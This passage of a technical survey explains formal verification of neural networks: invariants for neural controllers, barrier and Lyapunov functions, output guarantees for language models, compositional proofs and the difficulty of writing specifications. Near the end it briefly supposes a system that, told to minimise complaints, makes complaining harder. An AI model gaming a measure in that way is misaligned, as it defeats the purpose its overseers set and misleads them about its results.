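| −1 to 0 | 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 0 | −0.5 to 1 |

Both ranges for the next state lie inside the invariant, so the proof is complete. If every state in some part was certain to leave the invariant, the method would stop and report that the invariant is not inductive.

The tests used an object moving through a two-dimensional maze and controllers with two layers of equal size. The object's movement was noisy in half of the tests. In the undivided check, the SMT solver Z3 checked the whole inductive step at once, with a one-hour limit.

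| Neurons | Undivided, no noise | Undivided, noise | Divided, no noise | Divided, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 52 s | 40 s | 0.7 s | 0.8 s |
| 2 × 48 | 410 s | 3,002 s | 0.5 s | 0.4 s |
| 2 × 56 | 1,204 s | over 1 hour | 0.4 s | 0.5 s |
| 2 × 128 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 2.2 s (disproved) | 1.4 s |
| 2 × 1024 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 1.9 s | 5.2 s |

The undivided check never finished for networks larger than 2 × 56, but the divided check always did, and it showed that the proposed invariant for one controller was not inductive. Zhou and Tripakis also tried two reachability tools, NNV and JuliaReach, on the maze. NNV analysed 50 steps of the largest controller without noise in a few seconds, but both tools failed on some instances because their enclosures grew too large.

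The maze has only two state variables, so halving a box along each one produces four boxes. With twelve variables, as in the quadrotor benchmark, the same split would produce 4,096. The user also has to supply the invariant. For the maze it was a single rectangle slightly smaller than the safe region, but most systems will need a less obvious shape.

Hosseini and colleagues search for the invariant instead. One of their methods starts from the initial states and adds the states the system can reach in each further step, until a step adds nothing new. Another starts from all possible states and applies the system repeatedly until every state that remains is safe. They tested the methods on recurrent controllers that balance a pole on a cart. For a controller with two layers of 16 neurons, they proved that the pole stays within each of four angle limits forever, taking under 12 seconds per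 limit. For a controller with a single layer of 32 neurons, two of the four queries timed out at 10,000 seconds. The proofs assume that the cart starts at the centre with the pole upright, and they use a piecewise-linear approximation of its motion. As with recurrent networks alone, the general problem is undecidable.

### Training a network to be the invariant

Control engineers have long expressed invariants as functions. A barrier function B gives each state a number such that

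- B is at most 0 at every starting state,
- B is above 0 at every unsafe state, and
- if B is at most 0 now, it is at most 0 after the next step.

"B is at most 0" is then an inductive invariant, and the region it describes can have any shape. In continuous time, the third condition instead constrains how fast B changes at the edge of the region.

A Lyapunov function V shows that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step until the system gets there. It resembles the quantity that shrinks in a proof of total correctness, such as r in the division program. But r is a whole number and can fall only finitely many times, while V can keep falling forever, so V usually proves that the system approaches the target but not that it reaches it.

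The small network N, which outputs the absolute value of x, is a Lyapunov function for the controller that halves x, because its output falls from |x| to |x|/2 at each step. For the same controller, N(x) − 1 is a barrier function if x starts between −1 and 1 and the unsafe states lie beyond 1.5.

For a more complicated system, researchers train a network to be B or V. The training penalises violations only at sampled states, which guarantees nothing about the states in between, so a verifier must then check the conditions. For a Lyapunov function, the verifier joins the controller, a model of the plant and two copies of V into one network, and searches for a state at which V does not fall. Researchers can add any counterexample to the training data. They can also train the controller and the function together. Zhou and Tripakis mention work from 2019 that uses barrier functions in this way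 to produce controllers that are safe by design.

These queries are hard to verify for reasons largely unrelated to the size of the network. A local robustness query covers only a small box around one input, but V must decrease everywhere the system operates. The margin also shrinks to zero near the target. At x = 0.001, N decreases by only 0.0005, and a slightly loose bound or a rounding error can hide a difference of that size. Verifiers therefore usually exclude a small region around the target, so the proof shows only that the system gets close to the target.

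The verifier competition includes learned functions of this kind in its CERSYVE benchmark. Thin margins may partly explain why rounding errors caused PICID so much trouble there. Better branch and bound directly helps verify such functions. Kaulen and colleagues report that clipping sped up α,β-CROWN on stability problems that also involved learned Lyapunov functions.

### Text that a model writes itself

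A language model writes one token at a time and reads its own output before choosing the next. In the three conditions, the starting state is the prompt, the state is the text so far, and a step adds a token. Suppose the property is that the model never reveals a password it has seen. This property isn't inductive, because a text containing all but the last character of the password satisfies it, and the next token could complete the password. A proof would need a stronger condition that describes which texts the model will never continue by revealing the password, and nobody knows how to write that condition down. The state also grows with every token, so unlike Mamba's hidden state, it can't be enclosed in a box of fixed dimension.

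Random sampling makes the difficulty worse. Models usually sample the next token from softmax probabilities, which are always above zero in exact arithmetic. Any text can therefore follow any prompt, and no interesting invariant holds. Either something outside the network has to rule out some tokens, or the guarantee has to be about probabilities.

In constrained decoding, a small program follows the text as the model writes it and, before the model chooses each token, removes every token that would make valid text impossible. For balanced brackets, the program counts the brackets that are still open. It forbids a closing bracket when the count is 0 and the end of the text when the count is above 0. The invariant is "some valid text begins with the text so far", and each step preserves it whatever the model's weights are, because the proof is only about the program.

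The guarantee resembles partial correctness because the output follows the grammar if the model finishes. The model may reach a length limit before finishing and leave brackets open. The guarantee also covers only the form of the text, so a medical record can follow its grammar and still give the wrong dose.

*BEAVER* (2025) describes a verifier that explores the possible outputs for a prompt and keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the output meets a constraint. The lower bound starts at 0 and rises by the probability of each output found to meet the constraint. The upper bound starts at 1 and falls with each violation found. In a toy example with shell commands, the acceptable outputs "ls -la", "ls" and "echo ~" have probabilities of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.10. After ten steps, the lower bound is their sum, 0.58, and the upper bound is still 1.

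These bounds are certain at every step, unlike an estimate from random samples, so the user can stop at any time. If left running, the verifier eventually narrows the gap between the bounds to any chosen tolerance. But it has to go through outputs without an invariant that would cover many of them at once, so it works much better for short answers than for long ones. If every token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, and finding that it meets the constraint barely raises the lower bound.

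## Can a network be verified part by part?

Programmers rarely prove a large program correct in one piece. They give each function a contract of assumptions and guarantees, and they prove each contract separately. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, give the simplest rule for combining such proofs. For a system with components M₁ and M₂ and a property P:

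1. Prove that M₁ ensures P whenever some assumption A holds.
2. Prove that M₂ ensures A.
3. Conclude that M₁ and M₂ together ensure P.

Suppose the division program is a function whose contract assumes y > 0 and guarantees x = r + y·q and r < y. A programmer writing a clock program can call it with y = 60 to turn x seconds into q minutes and r seconds, and rely on r < 60 without examining the loop. One proof of the contract covers every caller, and a programmer who replaces repeated subtraction with a faster method has to prove only that the new function meets the same contract.

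Contracts that fit together are hard to write, even for programs. *Local Success Does Not Compose* reports that large language models still struggle to write them for programs of two to five functions. But a function at least has a purpose, which gives the writer a place to start.

A proof can split a neural network between its layers or treat the whole network as one component of a larger system. Splitting has mainly reduced memory use. Treating the network as a component has produced safety proofs that hold for unlimited time, but only where someone could write a contract for the network.

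### Cutting between the layers

The small network has two hidden values, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and its output is their sum. Suppose we cut it after the hidden layer. To prove that the output is at most 1.5, we need a condition on h₁ and h₂ that the first part guarantees and that implies h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.5.

| Condition on the hidden values | Does the first part guarantee it? | Largest output it allows | Proves "at most 1.5"? |
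|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ are each between 0 and 1 | yes | 2 | no |
| h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 | yes | 1 | yes |

No smaller box would help, because each hidden value reaches both 0 and 1. The proof needs the relation between the hidden values, which in this network is a slightly stronger version of the property itself. Proving that relation for the first part therefore takes as much work as verifying the whole network.

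In the clock program, the condition r < 60 comes from what division is for. A layer of a trained network has no stated purpose, so a tool has to compute a condition for it, usually again for each query.

### CoVeNN

Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, automate this with a tool called CoVeNN, which runs an existing verifier on each part of a network:

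1. Cut the network into parts, preferably where few values cross the cut, and make each part as large as the verifier can handle.
2. Compute a box that contains every output of the first part, use it as the input set of the next part, and continue to the end. If the last part satisfies the property, stop.
3. Otherwise, search for the smallest and largest values that actually occur at each cut. These give a smaller box, which may leave out some real values.
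4. Pick a box between the two and try to prove it. If the verifier falls short of a bound by some amount, loosen the bound by that amount, which makes it a proved bound.
5. Check the last part again with the tighter boxes, and repeat for up to four rounds.

In their example, two values cross the cut:

| Box | First value | Second value | Proved for the first part? | Enough for the second part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
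| Computed bounds | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 | yes | no |
| Values found by searching | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 | no | – |
| Box in between | −3 to 3 | −5 to 5 | no | – |
| Loosened box | −4 to 4 | −7 to 7 | yes | yes |

The verifier could not prove that the first value is at least −3. It did prove that the value falls below −3 by no more than 1, so −4 is a valid bound.

Duong and colleagues tested 20 robustness properties on each of seven networks, allowing an hour per property on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Three of the networks are autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. The other four are residual networks, image classifiers built from repeated blocks. The table shows how many properties each tool proved.

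| Network | Layers | Neurons | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | CoVeNN without refinement | CoVeNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, base | 20 | 43,000 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Autoencoder, wide | 20 | 86,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Autoencoder, deep | 28 | 44,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Residual, 6 blocks | 20 | 283,000 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Residual, 12 blocks | 38 | 627,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Residual, 18 blocks | 56 | 700,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
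| Residual, 36 blocks | 110 | 1,032,000 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | | | 11 | 14 | 45 | 95 |

The last two columns use NeuralSAT as the underlying verifier. CoVeNN proved 59 properties when it used α,β-CROWN instead. Most of the difference came from the autoencoders, which contain a type of layer that several of α,β-CROWN's optimisations do not support.

CoVeNN's main advantage is that it needs less memory. The smallest residual network fits whole on the graphics card, so CoVeNN did not cut it and proved the same number of properties as NeuralSAT. In a separate test on residual networks of increasing depth, both ordinary verifiers ran out of memory between 9 and 12 blocks. Duong and colleagues chose networks too large for existing verifiers, so the sevenfold improvement does not apply to smaller ones.

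The boxes discard all relations between the values that cross a cut, as in the small network. A counterexample for the last part may therefore be spurious, so CoVeNN returns only "proved" or "unknown".

Its contracts also can't be reused. Each box describes what one set of inputs produces at one cut, so a query about a different image needs new boxes at every cut. Duong and colleagues mention an earlier tool, Prophecy, that infers more general conditions based on which neurons in a layer are active. It uses only a single layer chosen by the user, and its published results cover only small networks such as ACAS Xu.

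### A controller with a contract

A contract is easier to write for a whole controller, because its inputs and outputs are physical quantities and the rest of the system determines what it must achieve. The bridges that Zhou and Tripakis compute between a controller and its plant are contracts of this kind. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) instead have a person derive the contract from the safety property. A verifier then proves that the network meets the contract, and a theorem prover shows that the system is safe with any controller that meets it.

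Their main example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The car has position p across the road, sideways velocity v and a sensor reading s, and w is the wind speed. In each time step:

- w changes by at most 1,
- p becomes p + v + w,
- s becomes the new p with an error of at most 0.25, and
- v becomes v + N(x), where N is the network and x contains the new reading x₀ and the previous reading x₁.

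The car must stay within 3 units of the centre of the road. The contract for the network is

if |x₀| ≤ 3.25 and |x₁| ≤ 3.25, then |N(x) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25

The difference x₀ − x₁ is roughly how far the car has just moved. An ideal controller would cancel that movement and bring the car back to the centre, which requires a change in velocity of −(x₀ − x₁) − x₀ = −2x₀ + x₁. The contract requires the network's output to differ from this by less than 1.25. For example, if the previous reading was 1 and the new one is 1.5, the ideal change is −2 and the network's output must be between −3.25 and −0.75.

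To show that this keeps the car on the road forever, take the invariant that p is within 3 of the centre and p + v + w is within 2. The second condition means that the car's next position would be within 2 of the centre if the wind did not change. One step preserves the invariant:

1. The wind changes by at most 1, so the new position p′ is within 3 of the centre.
2. Both readings are within 0.25 of the true positions, so they are within 3.25 of the centre and the contract applies.
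3. The car has just moved by p′ − p. If the wind now stays the same, its next position will be p′ + (p′ − p) + N(x) = 2p′ − p + N(x).
4. By the contract, N(x) cancels 2p′ − p except for sensor errors of at most 2·0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 and a deviation of less than 1.25. The result is within 2 of the centre, as the invariant requires.

The argument is sound because each step relies only on what the proof has already established about earlier steps. It looks circular because the contract applies only while the car is on the road, and the car stays on the road only because the network meets the contract.

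The verifier only has to answer a query with two inputs and a few linear inequalities. The query does not include wind or time, so the verifier does not have to enclose a growing set of reachable states.

### Joining the two proofs

Earlier work by Teuber and colleagues also gave guarantees without a time limit. It combined a network verifier with KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover, which is a program in which a person constructs a proof and the computer checks every step. But according to Daggitt and colleagues, Teuber's group joined the two results with pen and paper, so no program checked that both halves used exactly the same condition.

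Daggitt and colleagues avoid this with Vehicle, a small language in which the user writes the contract once. Vehicle translates the contract into a loss function for training, queries for the verifier Marabou, and a statement for the theorem prover. They proved the car safe in four theorem provers: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Supporting each took fewer than 1,000 lines of code in Vehicle, plus a library in the theorem prover.

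None of the theorem provers examines the network's weights. Each treats the network as an unknown function and accepts the contract as an axiom or assumption, so the final theorem depends on both Marabou and Vehicle's translation being correct. Daggitt and colleagues consider it impractical to load the network into the prover. Earlier attempts had trouble scaling and supported only three kinds of operation, while PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, has about 3,500. For Agda and Rocq, Vehicle can at least check that the network file has not changed since Marabou verified it. Proof certificates could eventually remove the need to trust Marabou, but Vehicle does not use them yet.

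### A contract for drug doses

The second case study by Daggitt and colleagues is a device that gives patients the antibiotic vancomycin. A network chooses each dose from the current drug concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration must never exceed a safe limit. Unlike the car, the drug concentration changes continuously, and a dose D adds

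C(t) = D·k/(V·(k − m)) · (e⁻ᵐᵗ − e⁻ᵏᵗ)

where t is the time since the dose, V is the patient's blood volume, and k and m are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug.

The proof requires enough time between doses for each one to peak before the next, so that the drug from earlier doses can only decrease. The contract therefore requires that the current concentration plus the new dose's peak not exceed the limit. Induction on the number of doses then proves that the concentration always stays within the limit.

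Under this contract, the theorem prover handles the calculus. The concentration peaks at t = ln(k/m)/(k − m), and with the example values k = 3.5 and m = 4.5 the peak is about 0.32·D/V, so the verifier has to check only a linear condition on the concentration and the dose. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long and includes the bounds on exponentials that this condition relies on.

Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first proof of its kind in a general-purpose theorem prover. They trained a network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 neurons, to show that the contract can be met. But the contract rules out only overdoses, so a network that always gives a dose of zero would also satisfy it. The model of the body is also simple, treating the patient as a single volume of blood.

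### Networks that read camera images

A contract for a camera's network might require that, for every image the camera could record from a given position, the network estimates that position to within half a metre. The guarantee is easy to write, but no formula describes the set of images. Researchers have tried several ways to address this problem.

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu propose collecting small contracts from the training data. In their example, a car must stop within three seconds if a traffic light is red. One contract, covering the brakes and the vehicle, states that the car stops in time if the network outputs "red". For the network, they group training inputs that are close together and have the same label, draw a ball around each group, and use a verifier to prove that the network gives every input in the ball that label. A monitor must switch the car to a safe mode whenever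 an input falls outside every proved ball.

On ACAS Xu, this method verified 177 regions. In 125 of them the network never gives a wrong advisory, and in the other 52 it never gives one particular wrong advisory. But ACAS Xu has only five inputs. For a camera, the monitor would probably reject most images, because two photographs of the same traffic light can differ by far more than the small changes that verifiers can usually handle.

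In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues instead derive the contract from the rest of the system. They study TaxiNet, a 24-layer network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet estimates from a picture how far the plane is from the centre line and which way it points. In the simplest version, the position is left, centre or right and the heading is left, straight ahead or right, giving nine possible estimates.

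The method removes the camera and the network from the model and allows any estimate at any time. It then works backwards from the states in which the plane leaves the taxiway or turns too far, and excludes every estimate that could lead to one. The result is the weakest assumption, which allows every sequence of estimates that keeps the plane safe.

Suppose the plane is on the right and points right. Three estimates are then safe: "right, pointing right", "right, pointing straight ahead" and "centre, pointing right". The last two are wrong, but all three make the controller turn left, as it should. The contract therefore allows mistakes that do not affect safety. The method works for a network of any size because it does not analyse the network. With 303 possible estimates, the method took 82 seconds.

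Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues have not proved that TaxiNet meets the contract, and they consider such a proof infeasible. They suggest using the contract to test and train the network, or to monitor it while the plane moves. In their model, a monitor that receives only the network's estimates can guarantee safety because the plane starts in a known state and each command has exactly one effect, so the commands determine where the plane is. A real plane is less predictable. For both versions of TaxiNet they tested, the probability of violating the contract at least once approached 1 as the number of steps grew, so a monitor would eventually have to intervene.

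In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) replace the guarantee with probabilities. For each true state of the plane, they count how often TaxiNet gives each estimate on a set of test images. A model checker then uses these frequencies in place of the camera and the network to compute the probability that the plane strays too far from the centre line.

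The frequencies depend heavily on the light. TaxiNet estimates the plane's direction correctly in 91% of bright images but 54% of dark ones, so Watson and colleagues treat the two conditions as separate scenarios of 20 time steps each. The table gives the worst-case probability of an error over two scenarios in a row, assuming the plane has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centre line and pointing straight ahead.

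| First scenario | Second scenario | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| bright | bright | 3.0% |
| bright | dark | 32.3% |
| dark | bright | 36.8% |
| dark | dark | 55.1% |
| mixed data | mixed data | 30.7% |

Scenarios also have contracts. Suppose that some condition on the probabilities of the plane's states holds before a scenario, that the chance of an error during the scenario is then at most ε, and that the condition holds again afterwards if no error occurs. If this is true of every scenario, the chance of an error in k scenarios, in any order, is at most

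1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

The condition serves as a loop invariant, but each scenario adds some risk. If ε is 1%, the bound is 9.6% for ten scenarios and 63% for a hundred.

These results are limited by the test images and don't cover fog, for example, if the images include none. The model also draws each estimate independently for a given state and lighting condition, but consecutive frames from a real camera are likely to produce similar errors.

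### Could interpretability supply internal contracts?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithm that a network's weights implement. If researchers knew what each part of a network does, they could write contracts for the parts.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on 151 very small transformers. Each reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. The transformers have a single attention layer, which gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one and then copies the numbers it gives most weight to. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy, averaged over all possible inputs:

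| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Analyse the paths through the model separately | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The shortest proofs lose much more, because the explanation does not account for everything the weights do. Each part of the model leaves a small unexplained error, and because it is unknown how these errors combine, the proof must allow for the worst combination. Similarly, the box around h₁ and h₂ allowed both values to be 1 at once. Gross and colleagues identify the way these errors add up as a key obstacle to applying the method more widely.

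*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two later papers, by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, that use compact proofs. It presents these proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations, since a better explanation should give a shorter proof or a tighter bound. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses network verifiers to find circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. For several vision models, it finds circuits that provably agree with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs.

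Researchers often explain a layer of a large language model by training a replacement network to reproduce the layer's outputs with a few active features that people can label. The replacement could serve as an internal contract only if it matched the model on every relevant input. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) prove upper bounds on the mismatch for the 2019 language model GPT-2 when an attacker may replace words with synonyms. The mismatch grows in later layers, where they doubt that the replacements still allow meaningful interpretation.

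Training a replacement for one layer with verification in mind reduced the proved bound on the mismatch by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the replacement's 20 strongest features could be proved to remain among the strongest after the word changes. Ladner and Althoff attribute this largely to the model itself, which changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word with a synonym.

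Ladner and Althoff hope eventually to verify an entire language model layer by layer. Current verifiers cannot propagate a set of inputs through the whole model, so they construct a separate input set for each layer from altered sentences. They do not prove that each layer's outputs stay within the input set assumed for the next, so the results for individual layers do not combine into a proof about the whole model.

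## Can a specification be written from intent?

The contracts for the car and the drug device came from people who could state in physical terms what the controller had to achieve. For some programs this is easier still. The full specification of a sorting routine takes two lines:

- no item in the output is smaller than the one before it
- the output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times

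A sorting routine is correct if and only if, for every input, its output is in order and contains the same elements as the input. Nobody can write such conditions for "recognise pedestrians". *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) observes that people use neural networks exactly when they have no logical specification of correctness.

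### Would a complete specification make the network unnecessary?

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) argues that specifying the inputs properly by hand is no easier than programming a solution directly. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because people need machine learning when they cannot write the specification, but then need the specification to verify the result.

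The argument is strongest for classifiers. A complete specification of a classifier gives the right label for every input. If a computer can evaluate that specification, it can classify an input by trying each of the ten or so labels and keeping the one the specification accepts, which makes the network unnecessary. A sorting routine is still useful when a specification exists, because the specification only checks answers, and a list of 20 different items has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, far too many to try.

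Even for a classifier, a network could be worth having if the complete specification took too much time or memory to use. ACAS Xu comes close to this case, since its networks were meant to use less memory than a lookup table that already contained the advice.

The argument does not apply to partial specifications. Property 3 of ACAS Xu rules out one of five advisories in a narrow range of encounters. It does not determine what the network should advise there or anywhere else, so nobody could use it in place of the network. For the same reason, a network can satisfy every such property and still give bad advice.

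### From requirements to numbers

A specification needs to cover only the inputs the network will receive in use, which researchers call the data manifold. This is usually a small part of the input space, since most arrays of pixels do not look like a picture of anything. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the manifold has no precise mathematical definition in most cases. The usual approach is to cover it with small boxes around the training examples, as in local robustness.

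These boxes cover very little. In MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, Geng and colleagues found that any two images of the same digit differ in at least one pixel by much more than 0.05, the largest change allowed in the 2021 verifier competition. Boxes of that size around the training images therefore contained none of the test images. Larger boxes do not solve the problem, since a box of size 0.2 around one training image of a 1 already included an altered image that the network classified as an 8.

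Requirements also use concepts that pixel values do not directly represent. A traffic rule is about pedestrians and crossings, while the network receives brightness values. Even "a similar picture" is hard to define, because cropping a photograph can change almost every pixel but leave much the same scene.

Inputs with clear meanings raise a further problem, which Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. Suppose an input is either "Yes" or "No", and the program codes these as 1.0 and 0.0. A query can require x = 0 or x = 1, but each such input doubles the possible combinations for the verifier, so 20 of them give about a million. Most users write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead, which also allows meaningless values such as 0.97.

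Suppose the small network's input is −1 for "No" and 1 for "Yes", and the property is "output at least 0.5". The network outputs 1 for both inputs, so the property holds for every meaningful input. A verifier that searches the whole interval from −1 to 1 will still report a counterexample at x = 0, which stands for neither answer.

Closing this gap takes an extra step in the proof. After the verifier proves a condition on the network's numbers, someone must show that this condition, together with the code that translates real objects into numbers and back, implies the requirement people care about.

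### Comparing two runs

Some useful properties avoid defining the right answer by comparing the network's outputs for two inputs. Researchers call these relational properties or hyperproperties.

| Property | The two inputs | The two outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Global robustness | differ by at most ε, anywhere in the input space | differ by at most δ |
| Monotonicity | are equal except that one chosen value is higher in the second | the second is at least as high as the first |
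| Fairness (one version) | are equal except for a protected attribute, such as sex | are the same decision |

The small network is globally robust with δ = ε, but it is not monotone, because it outputs 1 at x = −1 and 0 at x = 0.

These properties don't require correctness. A network that gives every applicant the same answer satisfies all three. Global robustness is also too strict for classifiers. Unless the network always chooses the same class, it will assign different classes to two almost identical inputs on either side of a boundary. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a version that exempts inputs near the boundary, where the network's confidence is low.

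Relational properties are also harder to prove, since the verifier needs two copies of the network and has to track how they relate. If two inputs to the small network are at most 0.1 apart, the outputs differ by at most 0.1. But each output ranges from 0 to 1, so bounding the copies separately shows only that the outputs differ by at most 1.

### Allowing rare failures

Mangal and colleagues propose requiring properties to hold with high probability instead of always. They argue that training is partly random, so a trained network is very unlikely to be right on every input. It may be reasonable to accept a network that fails only on inputs that almost never occur.

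Such a property depends on how often each input occurs. If every x between −1 and 1 is equally likely, the small network breaks the property "output at most 0.9" with a probability of 10%. If inputs above 0.9 or below −0.9 never occur, the probability for the same network is zero. In practice, the distribution has to come from available data, which raises the data manifold problem again in another form.

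Testers can estimate the probability by sampling, but rare failures require many samples. To show with 95% confidence that a network fails less than once in a million inputs, a tester needs about three million samples without a failure. Mangal and colleagues suggest using symbolic methods, such as abstract interpretation, to reduce the number of samples needed. A probabilistic guarantee is also weak against an attacker, who will look for the failing inputs that rarely occur by chance.

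### Specifications from the network itself

Geng and colleagues derive the specification from the network's neuron activations. For each digit, their program counts how often each neuron is active on that digit's training images. With a threshold of 99%, the pattern for a digit requires a neuron to be active if at least 99% of those images activate it, and inactive if at most 1% do. It ignores the other neurons. A lower threshold brings more neurons into the pattern, so fewer images match it. The table gives the results for the digit 1, which has 1,135 test images.

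| Threshold | Images of a 1 that match | Images of other digits that match |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 | 8 |
| 99% | 959 | 0 |
| 95% | 456 | 0 |
| 90% | 126 | 0 |

For the 99% pattern, Marabou proved that the network labels every matching input as a 1, however far it is from any training image. The pattern covers 84% of the test images of 1s, compared with none for the boxes. It also makes verification easier, because it fixes the phase of every neuron it includes.

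The specification is no longer independent of the network, so a mistake the network makes consistently becomes part of the pattern. The proof also does not show that every input that matches the pattern looks like a 1 to a person.

Later work by Geng and colleagues makes the patterns less strict. One of their methods drops neurons from a pattern one at a time, as long as Marabou can still prove the property. In the region of ACAS Xu encounters where the right advice is "weak left", boxes around three reference points covered about 4% of the region, while a pattern learned from the whole region and then simplified this way covered 32%. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, they could estimate patterns but not verify them.

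### Specifications from other programs

When a network replaces an older program, that program can guide the specification. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that choose streaming video quality or the rate at which a computer sends data. It is hard to say which video quality is wrong at a given moment, but engineers have tested the older algorithms for years. The paper's method groups similar recorded situations into boxes. For each box, it allows the network any output that at least one of the older algorithms chose there.

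Developers use a network to outperform those algorithms, so its outputs should sometimes differ from theirs. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore offer their specifications as guidance rather than strict requirements.

A second network can also help define the inputs. Suppose a generator network turns a few numbers, such as a car's position and the angle of the sun, into a picture. Connecting it to the classifier makes one larger network, and the precondition becomes a range for each of those numbers. The proof then covers only pictures the generator can produce, and the verifier cannot check whether these include everything a real camera would record.

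### Languages for specifications

Even a clearly stated property may be hard to write in a form that a verifier accepts. In the first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's query language, a file could refer to only one network, with one input list and one output list, and could not mention hidden neurons. To state a relational property, users had to merge two copies of the network into one. The verifier then could not share bounds between the copies, and the merged network it checked was not the one that would run. VNN-LIB is also verbose. Local robustness takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for a single small image.

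Version 2.0, whose release Matthew Daggitt announced on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025, removes several of these limits. It allows several networks in one query, and access to hidden layers. The following query, without its version line, asks for a violation of monotonicity in the small network:

```
(declare-network N
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network N2
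  (equal-to N)
  (declare-input X2 real [1])
  (declare-output Y2 real [1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X2[0] 1.0)))
(assert (<= X[0] X2[0]))
(assert (> Y[0] Y2[0]))
```

Declaring two networks "equal-to" each other means that both names refer to the same network, so a verifier can reuse its results for one copy. A similar statement, "isomorphic-to", covers networks with the same structure but different weights. The type "real" lets the verifier reason with exact numbers. According to Daggitt, anyone who uses this type accepts that the verdict may be wrong for the floating-point network that actually runs. Users still have to negate the property themselves.

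Two higher-level languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, spare them this work. A user can write that the label of every image in a data set stays the same under every small change, and the tool loads the images and generates the queries. In Cordeiro and colleagues' comparison, CAISAR works with many more verifiers and handles properties of several networks. Vehicle checks that list sizes match before verification and lets the user include the code that translates between real objects and numbers. In 2025 it was the only language with features meant to close the embedding gap. Both languages make a known requirement easier to state, but they do not help users define a concept such as "pedestrian".

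### Could advanced AI come with a proof of safety?

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want specifications to do much more. They propose that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to supply a quantitative guarantee of safety, made from three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
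- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it does not

The drug device in the previous section had the same structure, with a model of the body, a limit on the drug's concentration and a proof that no dose raises the concentration above that limit. Without a world model, a verifier can check a system's outputs but not what happens to the people who act on them.

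The first objection is that nobody can specify harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They describe "harm" as a vague predicate with disputed edge cases, and note that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many kinds of facts about the world. A developer could substitute something measurable, but a measure tends to stop serving its purpose when a system optimises strongly for it (Goodhart's law). For example, a system that has to minimise complaints could make it harder to complain.

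Rules in plain language have a similar problem. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should try to prevent imminent harm and avoid advice that could cause immediate physical harm if improper. *SpecEval* (2025) used AI judges to check whether models followed this rule. The judges marked answers explaining how to perform CPR as violations, which fits the rule's narrow wording but not its purpose, since CPR can save a life.

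Critics also doubt the world model. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a maintainer of a widely used software-testing library, argues that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone must now show that the model matches reality. The talk also criticises a related proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines which synthesise DNA should have to prove that each product is safe for humans. The speaker compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

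*Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues more formally that a system can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if the world model is wrong in a basic way. The cruise controller that became unsafe once its model included friction is a small example. Accurate predictions are not enough either. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, finds that errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning and later updates.

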